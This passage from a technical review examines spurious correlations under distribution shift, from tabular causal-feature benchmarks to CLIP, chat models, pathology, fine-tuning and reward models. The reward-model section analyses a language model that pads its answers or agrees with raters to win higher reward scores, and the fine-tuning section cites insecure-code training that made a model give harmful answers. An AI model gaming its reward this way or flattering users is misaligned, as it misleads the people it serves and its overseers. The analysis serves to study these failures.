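| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

On each set of features, the researchers trained 12 to 23 kinds of model, including boosted decision trees and neural networks. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each kind and chose among them using validation data from the training environments. The main comparison involved about 42,000 models.

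In all 16 tasks, the models with all features were the most accurate in both the familiar and the new environment, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features did at least as well as those with only the causal features in every task. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common label for everyone. In the new environment, using all features instead of predicting the same label for everyone raised accuracy by roughly one percentage point for diabetes but about 20 for income.

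In seven tasks, the causal models lost significantly more accuracy than the models with all features when the environment changed. They lost clearly less in only one task, death in hospital, where the causal model again predicted the majority label.

Five tasks had anticausal features. Models that used only these features did no better than a constant prediction in the familiar environment, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one. But adding anticausal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

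On the eight tasks with enough training environments for methods such as IRM, none of these methods outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) identified a causal parent in only one of the six tasks with reported results.

Nastl and Hardt also checked whether a mistake in sorting the features could explain the result. They removed the causal features one at a time, and for 14 tasks they tried 500 random subsets of all the features. Subsets beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a pupil answers an exercise correctly. Every subset that did so left out the skill that the exercise tests, which is almost certainly a cause of the answer.

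### Objections to the causal features

In theory, a predictor that uses all the causal parents of the label is stable. Four features cannot be all the causes of diabetes, and Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their strict definition may exclude important causes. The arguably causal set comes closer to meeting the theory's requirement, but it may also contain effects of the outcome.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, a 2026 conference presentation, give accuracies in new environments for the same three kinds of feature set:

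| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Boosted trees gain almost 7 points when they use the arguably causal set instead of the causal one, and only 0.3 more when they use all the features. Most of the apparent advantage of using all the features therefore comes from comparing them with the very few that are certain to be causes. For three of the five methods, the arguably causal set does better than the full set, but by at most a little over one point.

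Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that many of the supposedly causal features were unstable. They examined three tasks with especially large gaps, using Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between environments. In the income task, place of birth and race counted as causal, but their relation to the outcome changed a lot. Many non-causal features had a relation to the outcome that hardly changed, so it is unsurprising that models benefited from using them.

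Machlanski and colleagues infer that either the causal labels were wrong or unmeasured variables affected both the features and the outcome. A third possibility is that the features are real causes whose effects vary between settings, like the drug whose benefit depended on an unmeasured gene. Race affects income partly through discrimination, and employers may discriminate more in some regions than in others. Similarly, Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes may have improved results in Tennessee but did so much less in California.

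If any of these explanations is right, the theory can still be true, but its assumptions did not hold in these data. Nastl and Hardt reach a similar conclusion. They do not dispute the theory, but doubt that typical tabular data about people meet its conditions.

Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation in which a "causal" feature $x$ keeps its relation to the label while the relation of the "non-causal" features $r$ reverses. The model that uses only $x$ then performs best. But they generate the labels with $y = ax + s\,b^\top r + \text{noise}$, where $x$ and $r$ are both direct inputs, so both cause the label. The simulation therefore shows that stable features beat unstable ones after a reversal, which nobody disputes, but gives no reason to expect causes to be the stable features.

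### What a missing cause does to a causal predictor

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the success of ordinary training to hidden variables that affect both the inputs and the label and whose distribution differs between environments. A small linear model shows how much damage such a variable can do to a causal rule:

$$X = U + N_X, \qquad Y = X - 2U + N_Y$$

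Here $U$ is hidden and $N_X$ has variance 1. Within each environment, $U$ has mean $m$ and variance 0.1, and $m$ itself varies between environments with mean 0 and variance 9. Raising $X$ by one unit raises $Y$ by one unit, so the causal rule is $\hat{Y} = X$. Ordinary regression on the pooled data gives $X$ a weight of −0.80, because environments with a high average $X$ have a low average $Y$. This is *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

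A third rule also uses the average of $X$ in the environment, which equals $m$ and requires no labels. Its best version is $\hat{Y} = 0.82X - 1.82m$. The table gives each rule's mean squared error, leaving out the label noise $N_Y$, which adds the same amount to all of them:

| Rule | New environment with $m = 0$ | New environment with $m = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Causal weight on $X$ | 0.4 | 36.4 |
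| Ordinary regression on $X$ | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| $X$ and its average in the environment | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The causal rule correctly predicts the effect of intervening on $X$, but at $m = 3$ its error is ten times that of ordinary regression. Ordinary regression gets the sign of this effect wrong, yet it predicts fairly well in both environments because $X$ also carries information about $U$.

In a similar simulation by Reddy and colleagues, IRM, V-REx and Group DRO also learned a trend in the wrong direction. Models given statistics describing each environment's inputs learned the right trend, and adding a feature informative about the hidden variable improved predictions further. They conclude that good prediction under such shifts requires relations specific to each environment. They also report signs of hidden confounding in real tabular benchmarks, but this evidence is indirect because the data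 do not contain the hidden variables.

### Accuracy on the line

The shifts in these tasks may also have been too mild to favour causal predictors. In the earlier regression example, the spurious feature still improved predictions after the slope relating it to the label had fallen by two thirds. Nastl and Hardt's simulations also showed that causal features do best only after a strong shift.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many models on test data from the training distribution and on data from a different one. For many pairs of datasets, accuracy on the first predicted accuracy on the second very closely, and the models lay near a rising straight line when the two were plotted on suitable scales. The models usually lost accuracy on the new data, but their ranking stayed much the same. On such data, improving ordinary accuracy is the way to do better in a new environment.

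The pattern has exceptions, such as the real datasets mentioned earlier on which the two accuracies are inversely correlated. Teney and colleagues, who found these exceptions, argue that previous studies could miss such cases because of the models they compared. If every model comes from ordinary training, few or none will trade accuracy on familiar data for robustness, so the trade-off may not show up.

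The regression example can produce both patterns with the same models. Take three rules that give the spurious feature $X_2$ a weight of 0, 0.45 or 0.91 and the core feature the rest. Their squared errors are:

| Weight on $X_2$ | Training environment | Link halved | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.45 | 3.2 | 6.7 | 30 |
| 0.91 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 70 |

If the link is halved, the rule with the lowest training error also has the lowest error in the new environment, but reversing the link reverses the ranking. Someone who tested the rules only with the halved link would conclude that relying more on $X_2$ improves generalisation, even though it leads to much larger errors when the link is reversed.

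Salaudeen and colleagues argue that most leading benchmarks are misspecified. If relying on spurious features lowered accuracy in the new environment, models that use them to gain accuracy in the familiar environment should do worse in the new one, and accuracy in the two environments should no longer rise together. A dataset where they still rise together probably does not contain the kind of shift that robust methods are meant to handle.

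This inference is weaker if the models also differ in general quality. Suppose all the models in a comparison rely on the background to about the same degree, but some recognise animals better than others. Those models will score higher in both environments, even if relying on the background lowers every model's score by 20 points in the new one. A rising line is therefore good evidence of a weak test only if the comparison includes models that differ in how much they rely on the spurious feature.

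### How often the relation itself changes

Nastl and Hardt suggest a reason why using all the features works. If environments differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best prediction for a given person is the same everywhere. A flexible model with enough data will come close to that prediction, so dropping features can only lose information.

However, such pure covariate shift seems uncommon in tabular data about people. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with more than 86,000 model configurations. Their testbed, *WhyShift*, compares environments on the kinds of input that occur in both, to separate the accuracy lost to different inputs from the accuracy lost to a different relation between inputs and label.

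Suppose a model's error rate rises from 10% in the old environment to 20% in the new one. Among the kinds of people found in both, it rises from 11% to 18%. The changed relation between inputs and outcome then accounts for 7 of the 10 added percentage points, and the different mix of people accounts for the other 3.

Liu, Wang and colleagues found that the most common shift in their data was a change in the relation between the features and the label. Where these changes were strong, accuracy in the old environment predicted accuracy in the new one less reliably. These findings make Nastl and Hardt's explanation less plausible as a general account. They don't favor causal predictors either, because a missing variable can change the relation between the measured causes and the label as easily as it can change any other relation.

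The relation between features and label can change without changing the best classification. If the chance that someone has a low income rises from 60% in one environment to 80% in another, "low income" is the better guess in both. Using all features can therefore give the best accuracy even when the predicted probabilities are badly wrong.

### Why ordinary training sometimes finds the stable feature

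Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, propose that ordinary training does well when the training environments differ strongly from one another. They tested this on Colored MNIST, first with the usual training environments, in which colour disagrees with the label in 10% and 20% of images, and then after raising the 20% to 50%. The table gives accuracy in the unseen environment:

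| Method | Training at 10% and 20% | Training at 10% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| V-REx | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| IRM | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 64.5% | 64.5% |

A further experiment increased the difference between the training environments in ten steps. With ordinary training, accuracy rose from 28% to 56% in the unseen environment and fell from 84% to 73% in the first training environment.

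Ordinary training pools the data and ignores which environment each image came from, so the difference between the environments cannot have helped it. Two equally large environments where colour and label disagree 5% and 25% of the time produce the same pool as two with 15% disagreement each. But Zheng and Teng's change also lowered the average agreement between colour and label from 85% to 70%. A digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, so colour went from being a better cue than shape in the pooled data to being a worse one.

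Their analysis of a regression example supports this interpretation. If the label noise has variance $b$ and the noise in the spurious feature has variance $c$, ordinary regression gives the spurious feature a weight of $b/(b+c)$. A large $c$ makes this weight small even if $c$ is the same in every environment. Varied data helps ordinary training only to the extent that it weakens the spurious correlation in the pooled data.

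IRM uses the difference between environments, and it gained 42 points compared with 21 for ordinary training. However, it scored 15.2% on the original task, where Arjovsky and colleagues reported 66.9%. The network trained on grey images also did worse than theirs, so the training set-up may have been poorly suited to the task.

Zheng and Teng also state a general theorem that sets an upper limit on the share of environments where a predictor is wrong, a limit that falls as the environments become more different. They state it for any predictor, including one that ignores the data and is wrong in every environment, so it cannot hold without a further condition.

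### What would settle the dispute

Nastl and Hardt think proponents of causal methods should provide real datasets where these methods succeed. Salaudeen and colleagues' argument implies that most current datasets could not show such a success. Both may be right, since causal methods could be useful under shifts that are rare in the available data.

A study could test whether mild shifts explain the poor results of causal predictors by using labelled data from many new environments to measure how much the link between each non-causal feature and the label has changed. If mild shifts are the reason, causal predictors should catch up with ordinary ones as these links weaken and outperform them once enough links reverse. If causal predictors still did worse after clear reversals, missing causes or unstable effects would be the more likely explanation.

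The causal structure of each task also matters. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) proves, for a class of models, that ordinary and invariant training approach the same solution under covariate shift and need similar amounts of data. When the inputs include effects of the label, or unmeasured variables confound the relation between inputs and label, ordinary training stays biased however much data it has, so invariance should help most in these tasks. But adding effects of the label to the inputs helped in all five of Nastl and Hardt's tasks that had them.

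Researchers should report performance in the worst environment as well as the average. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) introduces a causally motivated training method of the same name and reports that, on real datasets, it is competitive with other methods on average across environments and better than all of them in the worst one.

Even if causal methods clearly beat ordinary training on suitable datasets, that would not show how much they matter in practice. If researchers choose datasets because ordinary training fails on them, the results cannot show how often ordinary training fails in deployment. Measuring that would require tracking a representative sample of deployed models in new environments, including those where nothing goes wrong.

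### Adapting unstable features with provisional labels

Developers may be able to decide for each new environment whether to use an unstable feature, instead of using it everywhere or never. They often have unlabelled inputs from the new environment before they need predictions there, and under some assumptions they can use these inputs to infer how the feature now relates to the label.

In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood and colleagues (2023) train a predictor on features whose relation to the label is stable. In a new environment, this predictor assigns provisional labels to the unlabelled inputs. The method then learns how the unstable features relate to these labels, corrects for the stable predictor's known error rates, and uses both the stable and unstable features to predict the label.

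Colored MNIST shows why this can work even though many of the provisional labels are wrong. Suppose a stable predictor uses only shape and is right 75% of the time for both labels, which are equally common. In training, green usually meant label 1. Let $q$ be the unknown share of green images in the new environment that have label 1. The stable predictor will answer 1 on a share

$$0.75q + 0.25(1-q) = 0.25 + 0.5q$$

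of the green images. If developers observe that it answers 1 on 30% of them, they can solve for $q = 0.1$. Green now means label 0 in 90% of cases, and developers have learned this without a single true label.

The combined prediction follows from Bayes' rule. Shape gives odds of 3 to 1 for the label it indicates, and colour now gives odds of 9 to 1. The combined odds are 27 to 1 when the two agree, and 3 to 1 in favour of colour when they conflict. Predicting from colour is therefore best in every case. It gives 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for shape alone, so the combined prediction benefits from the same reversal that makes an ordinary network fail.

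The calculation requires the stable and unstable features to be independent once the label is known. If the shape predictor tends to predict 1 on green images for some reason other than their label, such as green digits being harder to read, its mistakes will look like information about colour. For example, if green is uninformative ($q = 0.5$) but the predictor predicts 1 on 60% of green images instead of 50%, the estimate of $q$ will be 0.7, and the method will wrongly use green as evidence for label 1.

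The stable predictor must also be better than chance, and its error rates must hold in the new environment. Finding such a predictor has been difficult for invariance methods. Reddy and colleagues note that ordinary training remained competitive with Eastwood and colleagues' method on a medical dataset that was not built for this problem.

### Choosing features from unlabelled data

Zuo and Wang, whose example with a missing cause appeared earlier, propose *environment-adaptive covariate selection* (EACS). It chooses which features to use in each environment, and it does not need to know which ones are causes. The basic version has four steps:

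1. Fit a separate predictor for each candidate set of features, using the pooled training data.
2. Summarise the inputs of each training environment, for example by their variances and correlations.
3. Measure every predictor's error in each training environment, and learn a rule that maps the summaries to the predictors with low errors.
4. In a new environment, compute the same summary from unlabelled inputs and use the predictor that the rule selects, or a weighted average of several.

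In their example, $Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y$, $X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X$, and $C_1$ is unmeasured. Using $X$ to predict $Y$ becomes harmful once enough noise enters $X$. This noise also raises the variance of $X$, so one can learn a rule that drops $X$ when its variance is high.

This works only if shifts that call for different choices leave different traces in the inputs. Suppose that training involved no shifts, and that noise with variance 6 then enters either $X$ directly or the unmeasured cause $C_1$. The variance of $X$ rises from 3 to 9 in both cases, and the observed inputs have exactly the same distribution. The squared errors, however, are very different:

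| Where the noise enters | Using $C_2$ only | Using $C_2$ and $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ directly | 2 | 3 |
| The unmeasured cause $C_1$ | 8 | 3 |

Dropping $X$ is right in the first case and a serious mistake in the second. No method that uses only the unlabelled inputs can distinguish the two cases, so developers would need outside knowledge about which kind of shift is likely. EACS also needs some training environments in which the unstable feature became harmful, since otherwise it cannot learn when to drop that feature. Because it works from a summary of many inputs, it cannot make a prediction for a single person from an unfamiliar environment.

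Zuo and Wang tested EACS on hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., treating each of 730 days as an environment and predicting rentals from four weather measurements. They compared it with fixed predictors and with a *contextual* predictor, which uses the same summary but lets the weight of every feature change with it. The mean squared errors were:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 |
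| EACS | 33.78 |
| Ordinary regression | 35.08 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 |
| ICP | 47.44 |

ICP identified no causes, so it predicted the average. Anchor regression's selected settings made it almost identical to ordinary regression. EACS had about 4% less error than ordinary regression, and the contextual predictor had 13% less. Adapting to the environment clearly helped here, but adjusting the weights helped more than choosing features.

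The task was to predict the logarithm of income from census data on 51 American states and territories. The errors were 0.6134 for the contextual predictor, 0.6140 for EACS and 0.6165 for ordinary regression. These differences were small compared with the variation between groups of states.

The contextual predictor's flexibility can also lead to large errors in unfamiliar environments. The census results above used a summary that the method learned from the data. With a simpler, fixed summary, the contextual predictor's average error almost doubled to 1.18, mainly because of Alaska, whose summary lay far outside the range of the training states. Its error in Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for EACS and 0.78 for ordinary regression. EACS limits this risk. The version Zuo and Wang applied to the census data multiplies each feature by a number between 0 and 1 inside one shared linear predictor,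 so it can shrink a feature's weight in an unfamiliar environment but cannot enlarge or reverse it.

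## Do large pretrained models still rely on spurious correlations?

Most of the methods described so far assume that developers train a model for one task on data they have collected. Many developers now start from a model pretrained by someone else on hundreds of millions of captioned images or on a large part of the text on the internet. Such data contain far more exceptions to spurious correlations than a single dataset does, including cows on beaches and cows in cartoons. But some correlations also hold in the world, where most cows do stand on grass, so adding more photographs doesn't remove them.

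Recent tests suggest that broad pretraining reduces a model's reliance on spurious features but does not eliminate it. They also suggest that fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller dataset, can lead it to rely on new ones.

### What better pretraining improves

*DINOv3* (2025) provides one sign of improvement. It introduces an image network pretrained without labels. A simple classifier using this network's features was 13 points more accurate on ObjectNet than one using features from its predecessor, DINOv2. ObjectNet shows objects outside their typical contexts but also varies their pose, so less reliance on backgrounds may not explain the whole gain.

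Language models show a similar trend. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI with DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model from 2021, than with BERT, from 2018. The paper attributes this to general improvements in language models between 2018 and 2021.

Even with good features, the final classifier can use a spurious one. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) trained classifiers on fixed features from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained to match images with captions. The task was UrbanCars, in which both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. Most of the debiasing methods tested had lower worst-group accuracy than a linear classifier with no debiasing.

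### CLIP on new backgrounds

CLIP can classify a picture without training on the task, by comparing it with a short caption for each class and choosing the best match. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tested how much the match depends on the background. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put each object in front of 20 backgrounds, such as a beach or a kitchen.

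A mid-sized CLIP model (ViT-B/16) was on average 24 points less accurate on these 33,000 pictures than on the originals. Accuracy barely fell for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others.

To find out which errors came from the background, the researchers hid one region of the picture at a time from the model and measured how much the match with the predicted class weakened. They counted an error as background-driven if the regions that mattered most lay mainly in the background. The table gives results for five of the 18 models they tested. The last column multiplies each model's error rate by the share of its errors that were background-driven:

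| Model | Accuracy on new backgrounds | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors per 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3 |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4 |
| CLIP trained on LAION-2B, ViT-bigG | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8 |
| CLIP trained on DFN-5B, ViT-H | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5 |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B/32 | 54.8% | 36.0% | 16.3 |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that size alone does not stop models from relying on backgrounds. The share of errors driven by backgrounds supports this, although the most accurate model made fewer such errors in total. SigLIP 2, a newer Google model from 2025, made more than twice as many as any of the other four models. When the researchers shrank the object, the share rose to about 30% even for the most accurate model.

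The same method showed that a fall in accuracy can overstate a model's reliance on backgrounds. CounterAnimals, an earlier benchmark, divides animal photographs into an easy and a hard set, and researchers had used the accuracy gap between the sets to measure this reliance. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but only 6% to 7% of the errors in either set were background-driven. Those errors made up 2.0% of the easy set and 3.4% of the hard set, so the background accounts for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most of the errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

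Both measures have weaknesses. Editing an image to replace the background can also distort the object, which would exaggerate the background's effect. A new background may also cause an error even if the model's prediction depends mainly on regions of the object.

### Objects that rarely appear together

A model's training data can show which combinations it has rarely encountered. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, counted pairs of words in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million images. They measured how strongly two concepts go together by their *pointwise mutual information*:

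$$\mathrm{PMI}(c_1, c_2) = \log \frac{p(c_1, c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

The pointwise mutual information of two words is zero if they appear together as often as chance would predict, and negative if they appear together less often. Dividing by the words' separate frequencies matters because rare pairs often consist of rare words, and a model may fail on rare words because it has seen too few examples of them.

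Qu and Xie then generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object together with something else. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was 14 points more accurate on the 5% of images with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. Among four models, the gap was only slightly smaller for the largest (13.4 points) than for the smallest (14.8 points).

An image generator might draw unusual pairs badly, so the researchers also edited real photographs, pasting in a small picture of a second object that covered at most 10% of the image. Objects that rarely accompany the main one lowered accuracy by up to 10 points. Fine-tuning on such edited photographs cut the gap to 1 point on new ones but made little difference on the generated images, so the model had not learned to handle unusual combinations in general.

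Chat models that use CLIP to process images have the same weakness. LLaVA-1.5 (2023) answered questions about images less accurately when the concepts involved rarely occur together. When the concepts often occur together, it tended to answer "yes" whatever the correct answer. *SpurLens* (2025) similarly found that multimodal models recognised objects less well without their usual cues and reported objects that weren't there when the cues were present.

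### How often chat models fall for a cue

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a test from the mistakes of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. GPT-4o wrongly answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images. GPT-4o and then human annotators narrowed these errors down to 194 that a misleading cue seemed to explain. For instance, a model may say that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, even in bright sunshine.

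For each question, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 questions for which the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points in at least one of three models. With only ten images of each kind, some of these gaps could be due to chance. A model that is right half the time with or without the cue has a 13% chance of showing such a gap, and the chance that at least one of three such models shows one is about a third if the models are independent. Nearly two thirds of the candidate questions passed, so most of the 124 probably reflect a real effect.

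The researchers tested 15 models. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, was right 50.0% of the time on the generated images with a cue, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 37.4% and 78.8%, and the much weaker LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.6% and 64.0%. Guessing would give 40.7% on the questions with a cue. The newer models were more accurate on both kinds of question, but the gap between the two kinds was almost as large for o3 as for LLaVA-1.5.

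These scores show that the cues can mislead capable models, but not how often this happens, because the researchers selected questions that models got wrong. The 124 confirmed cases make up about 1% of GPT-4o's errors on the original questions. The true share may be higher because the selection was strict. Models released since spring 2025 may do better.

Fine-tuning on the generated images with misleading cues raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-11B, a 2024 model from Meta, from 41.6% to 80.0% on original questions with cues it had not been trained on. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8%. Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the model learned to attend to the whole scene and had previously relied on shortcuts for some of its accuracy on ordinary questions. Another possible explanation is that it learned a new shortcut, rejecting the most obvious answer, because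 the answer suggested by the cue was always wrong in the fine-tuning data. Adding ordinary questions to the training set reduced both the loss and the gain, with scores of 71.2% and 64.7%.

### Lower accuracy within groups of patients

In pathology, researchers have looked for shortcuts by testing models on subgroups of patients. The University of Warwick's March 2026 press release, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, describes a study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* by Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and others. They examined models that predict *biomarkers*, such as mutations in a particular gene, from microscope images of tumours. If reliable, these predictions could save the cost and delay of a molecular test.

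*Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (The Pathologist, 2026) describes a study of 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. Many biomarkers occur together. For example, mutations in the gene *BRAF* often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair. A model could therefore predict the mutation from tissue changes associated with MSI.

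The researchers tested this by comparing only patients who were alike in a linked marker, in tumour grade (a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks) or in the total number of mutations. The models' accuracy often fell substantially. In some tasks, the models scored just over 80% on the full set of patients, while predictions based on tumour grade alone scored about 75%.

The University of Warwick release treats the lower accuracy within subgroups as proof that the models rely on shortcuts, but a model with no shortcut can show the same pattern. Suppose a mutation makes tissue more abnormal, and a model reads only this abnormality, on a scale from 1 to 4. Pathologists call levels 3 and 4 high grade. In 200 invented patients, the numbers at each level are:

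| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the mutation | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Without the mutation | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

A common measure of such a model is the chance that it ranks a random patient with the mutation above a random patient without it, counting ties as half. The chance is 75% for all patients but only 62% among those with high-grade tumours. Holding grade fixed removes part of the signal that the mutation itself produced. Grade alone would score 70%, close to the model's 75%, even though the model uses only an effect of the mutation.

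Whether a lower score within subgroups indicates a shortcut therefore depends on why the markers are linked. If the mutation causes the higher grade, a lower score is expected. If the two merely tend to occur in the same patients, the lower score suggests that the model has learned to recognise the wrong marker. Testing the models on patients in whom the usual link is absent or reversed would help separate the two explanations.

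Average accuracy can mislead whether or not large pretrained models still rely on spurious correlations. A doctor who already knows that a tumour is high grade needs the model's accuracy on high-grade tumours, which is lower than its average accuracy over all patients.

### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets and often come from a single source, so they can introduce new correlations. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) therefore distinguishes correlations that a language model learned in pretraining from those it learns in fine-tuning. Developers could prevent the fine-tuning correlations but would have to remove those already learned in pretraining.

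Fine-tuning can also teach a model unwanted behaviour that is far removed from the task. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a study by Betley and colleagues in which training a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about ethics. Nobody expected this correlation, so nobody could have labelled it in advance. The 2026 paper presents a method that tries to identify the factor behind such a correlation without labels. The method stops fine-tuning from increasing the model's reliance on the factor, but does not delete it, because the model may need it for legitimate purposes. According to the paper's theory, the method identifies strong spurious correlations more accurately than weak ones, so the subtler ones are the most likely to remain.

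Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three ways to fine-tune a language model:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers.
- *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.
- *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO) needs no pairs and learns from single answers marked as good or bad.

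They planted a misleading pattern in 10% or 90% of the training data. In one case, for example, the correct answers contained a date and the incorrect ones did not. The models were three versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.2, from 2024, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent, first with 10% and then with 90% of the data affected:

| Task and pattern in the good answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
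|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: contain certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Arithmetic: always between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions on a text: contain certain words | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Questions on a text: contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions on a text: come from its last 70% | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
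| Questions on a text: always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: use only three given words | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

In two other instruction tasks, nearly all the models scored close to zero at both levels. Across the nine patterns and three methods, accuracy fell by more than five points in only four of 27 cases. The largest fall came when most of the training answers were "no answer", which resembles a change in label frequencies more than a spurious feature.

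Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO suit arithmetic and SFT suits questions about a text, but the training settings could also explain the results. SFT went through the data three times and the other methods once, and its learning rate was four times KTO's and almost seven times DPO's. SFT therefore probably changed the models much more, whether that helped or hurt. DPO's scores on the questions about a text stayed between 28% and 31% whatever the pattern, as one would expect if it had barely changed the original models. Scores for those models, or for models trained on data without any pattern, would have settled which explanation is right.

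A model's accuracy can also stay stable even if it has learned the pattern. If it has learned to put a date in every answer, its accuracy does not fall as long as the rest of the answer is correct.

### Length, formatting and agreement in reward models

DPO and KTO learn directly from judgements of answers. Another common approach first trains a separate *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer. It gives each answer a score $r$, and training fits the scores so that

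$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Anything that accompanies preferred answers, such as length, headings, bullet points or agreement with the user, can raise the score. Shuieh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on preferences learned only to write longer answers.

A small model shows how this happens. Suppose the quality $u$ of an answer has variance 1. The reward model reads quality imperfectly from the content, as $s = u + N_s$. Longer answers also tend to be better, because writers who know more have more to say, so length is $z = u + N_z$. If both noise terms have variance 1, the best estimate of quality is

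$$r = \frac{s + z}{3}$$

with a squared error of 1/3. As in the earlier regression example, the spurious feature receives weight because it is informative in the training data.

Now the language model learns to pad its answers, which adds $t$ to their length without improving their quality. The score rises by $t/3$ and the squared error becomes $1/3 + t^2/9$. Padding with $t = 3$ raises the score as much as improving quality by 1.5 would, and padding is probably much easier to learn.

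Padding is an intervention on length, so it breaks the link between length and quality. This shift differs from a move to a new hospital because the training itself causes it. Training rewards the language model for producing answers that the reward model overrates, so the shift tends to grow as training continues. Choosing the highest-scoring of several ordinary answers would do no harm in this example, because their lengths still indicate quality.

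One remedy based on causal reasoning is to collect comparisons in which someone has lengthened or shortened answers at random without changing their quality. Length then carries no information about quality, and the best estimate is $s/2$. Its squared error is 1/2, so it is less accurate on ordinary answers, but padding cannot affect it. It becomes the better choice once $t$ exceeds about 1.2.

This remedy fails if people actually prefer the feature. Raters who like to be agreed with will still choose the answer that agrees with them when agreement varies at random, because agreement is a cause of the label. Comparing raters with different opinions would not help either, because each group prefers agreement with its own views, so the relation is stable across groups. Preference is the wrong label in this case, and developers need another one, such as whether an expert has found the answer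 correct.

### When the pretraining data are unknown

Qu and Xie could relate CLIP's errors to its training data because LAION-400M is public. LLaVA-1.5 uses OpenAI's own CLIP, whose training data have not been published, so Qu and Xie built a second version of LLaVA on a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. The original version was also less accurate on pairs that are rare in LAION-400M. This suggests that OpenAI's data contain similar patterns, but nobody outside the company can check.

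Even when the data are public, counting words in captions can miss the background correlations that most affect an image model. People write captions about what they find worth mentioning, and few people who photograph a cow write that it is standing on grass.

Without the training data, testers also cannot check whether a model has already trained on pictures like those in the test, a problem noted earlier with ImageNetBG and DomainBed. They can still add or remove a cue in an image or text and compare the model's answers. This measures that cue's effect whatever the training data were, but only for cues that someone has thought to test.
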